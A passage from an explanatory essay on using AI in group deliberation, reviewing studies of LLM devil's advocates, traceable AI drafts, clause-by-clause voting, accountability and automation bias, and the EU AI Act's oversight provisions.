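A group can also appoint someone to argue against the draft. People who play devil's advocate often argue unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about how colleagues will see them. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so it could raise the objections that the polite experts in the PolicyPad study kept to themselves.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an LLM devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone, saw an AI model's recommendation, discussed the case with the others and predicted again. The majority's answer became the group's decision.

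Some groups had no devil's advocate, and the others had one of four versions that ran on GPT-3.5. Each version challenged either the AI's recommendation or the majority's first view, and either posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. Only the version that kept challenging the AI's recommendation throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, probably no more than about seven percentage points.

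That is weak evidence for the remedy. The *p*-value was 0.047, and if none of the four designs worked, at least one would still produce a result this strong about one time in six. More importantly, Chiang and colleagues found no sign that any design made groups less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. The benefit came mainly in the kinds of cases the AI had been trained on, where it was more often right. A critic may have improved the discussion without reducing commission errors.

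Groups that worked with the most effective critic were the most accurate, but their members gave the lowest ratings of their own performance and teamwork. An organiser who relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore have dropped the most effective critic.

Groups can also trust a critic too much. The critics assigned to challenge the AI did so in every case, even when it was right. The AI was right in 56 per cent of cases on average, and each case had only two possible answers, so these critics argued for the wrong answer more often than the right one. If 4 of a draft's 40 clauses were faulty, a critic that objected to every clause would object to 36 sound ones. Members might ignore it, or they might accept a fluent objection as uncritically as they had accepted the clause.

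An assistant that objects selectively might avoid this. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes one that identifies where it and the user disagree, discusses those points and can change its recommendation. An exploratory study on graduate admissions suggested that such an assistant could improve accuracy and help users rely on it appropriately. But a system that defends its own draft might also talk a member out of a correct objection. A separate model, or a person, would be a more independent critic.

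### Links, challenges and separate votes

Members who want to check a draft's fidelity need to see which comments it came from. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, by Wajdi Zaghouani, sets out a detailed design for this. The software would link each clause to the comments most similar to it in meaning, then remove a comment and write the clause again to test whether that comment had affected the wording.

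Members could use the links in either direction, to check why a clause was there or what had happened to a comment they had submitted. Tracing comments forward would help reveal omission errors, which the links in Konya and colleagues' software could not do.

Zaghouani also proposes a different way to choose between candidate drafts, using the score

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure.

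Coverage measures how closely the draft reflects each cluster of comments, and diversity does the same for minority clusters only. Erasure measures how much the draft omits of the criticisms participants marked as important. Representatives of the participants would help set limits in advance on the four weights, α, β, γ and δ. The Habermas Machine searches for statements that people will endorse, whereas under this rule a popular draft could lose because it ignored an important objection.

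In Zaghouani's worked example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions only "inclusive design". The software gives it a similarity of 0.52 to their comments, below the suggested threshold of 0.7, and flags the gap. One of the 12 challenges the clause because it doesn't mention wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The software offers three new wordings, and she picks one. Later the whole group votes on the finished text.

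This is a blueprint with no results, and some of its numbers look impractical. A participants' veto would need support from 20 per cent of active members, or 40 people in the example, so the 12 could not trigger one by themselves. For 500 participants, the design allows facilitators half an hour for review. If 50 participants each submitted one challenge, a facilitator who had to look at them all would have 36 seconds for each. Detailed attribution may also discourage people from commenting frankly, as Zaghouani acknowledges, and a clause with five links beside it may look verified to a member who opens none of them.

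Zaghouani estimates that a proper test with about 750 people would cost $11,000 to $15,000. It would include versions without the links and versions without the challenges, to show what each contributes. The planned measures don't include planting errors in the draft, which would show whether members use the links to catch misstatements or just find the links reassuring.

Voting on each clause separately is much simpler. It prevents a weak clause from passing just because the rest of the proposal is popular, and it gives members a natural point at which to object. Konya and colleagues' voters approved some clauses much more strongly than others, but nobody compared them with people who voted only on the whole policy. Research on hiring provides some indirect support. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, users of an AI tool made better decisions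 when it rated candidates on several factors than when it gave each candidate a single overall score.

An assembly can approve every clause separately and still produce a text that most of its members think is unworkable. Suppose Asha votes to have a counsellor available at all hours and against a limit on staff. Ben votes the other way on each, and Carol supports both. Each clause passes two to one, although Asha and Ben agree that the service cannot provide a counsellor at all hours with limited staff. The assembly therefore needs a final vote on the whole text, and it also needs a time for someone to ask what is missing.

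### Making people answer for accuracy

Before a group adopts a text, organisers can make named people responsible for its accuracy. In theory, people check more carefully if they expect to have to justify what they approved. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

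Two other attempts to reduce automation bias failed. Mosier and colleagues held some of the pilots in their 1998 study more accountable than others, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. BrainFacts reports that reminding users of the hiring tool that the final decision was theirs did not help either.

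Perhaps professionals already feel responsible, so a further reminder adds little, while students in an experiment start with almost nothing at stake. It may also matter whether anyone will ask for an explanation. None of these studies involved a drafted text. To make members accountable in practice, an assembly could list a draft's factual claims, each with the name of the person who checked it and the source she opened. This is more demanding than a general statement that members are responsible, and Tromsø's managers lacked this kind of record.

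If a group names one person to check an AI draft and everyone else stops checking, that person may catch fewer faults than several independent readers would. Accountability can also encourage people to defer to the AI. The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk-assessment software did so partly because it lowered their personal risk. If members expect more blame for overruling the AI than for following it, holding them accountable will make automation bias worse.

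Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias and can disregard or override the output. Awareness alone may not reduce the bias much, given the limited effect of warnings.

The article probably doesn't cover most drafting tools, because it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that help judges interpret facts and law, and systems intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. A tool that drafts a council's resolution or a citizens' assembly's recommendations would not normally fall into either category, though one designed to produce persuasive text for a referendum campaign might. The duties do not yet apply even to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, an amending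 law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Whether AI should write the text at all

Some people who build deliberation tools would keep AI out of substantive writing. In their designs, people supply all the reasoning, and the software only helps them find their way around the discussion, for example by pointing out unanswered questions. Members then have no AI-drafted clause to accept by mistake. Research on writing assistants supports this caution, because suggestions seem to have shifted the opinions even of people who accepted none of them. A right to challenge clauses is therefore little use to members who do not realise that a draft has changed their minds.

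Restricting the AI to this role does not remove automation bias, though. A member who reads only the comments the software highlights may miss an important one it did not highlight, which is a typical omission error.

Zaghouani, by contrast, accepts AI drafts as long as participants can trace, challenge and ultimately reject them. The best argument for this is that somebody or something has to condense several thousand comments. A human secretariat would also leave things out, and would rarely link its sentences to the comments behind them. There is also evidence that objections can change an AI-drafted text, since the minority's weight in the Habermas Machine's statements rose after participants wrote critiques.

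The disagreement depends largely on whether people will use their right to object. A safeguard that works only when somebody checks could fail when an assembly needs it. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies could edit every one, yet most still missed the dangerous errors. Zaghouani concedes that it is unclear whether all groups would use the challenges equally, and that the whole process could become just for show if institutions ignored what people said.

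The right to object should work best for catching places where a draft misrepresents what participants said. A woman who wrote about wheelchair access knows what she meant and has a reason to check that the draft says it. A false statistic or an unworkable deadline misrepresents nobody, so each member can leave it to the others to catch. Organisers who allow AI drafts would need to assign someone to check facts and practicalities, even if every participant can challenge every clause. For a committee of twelve, it is easier to have members answer an AI's questions for a few minutes and then write the clause themselves.
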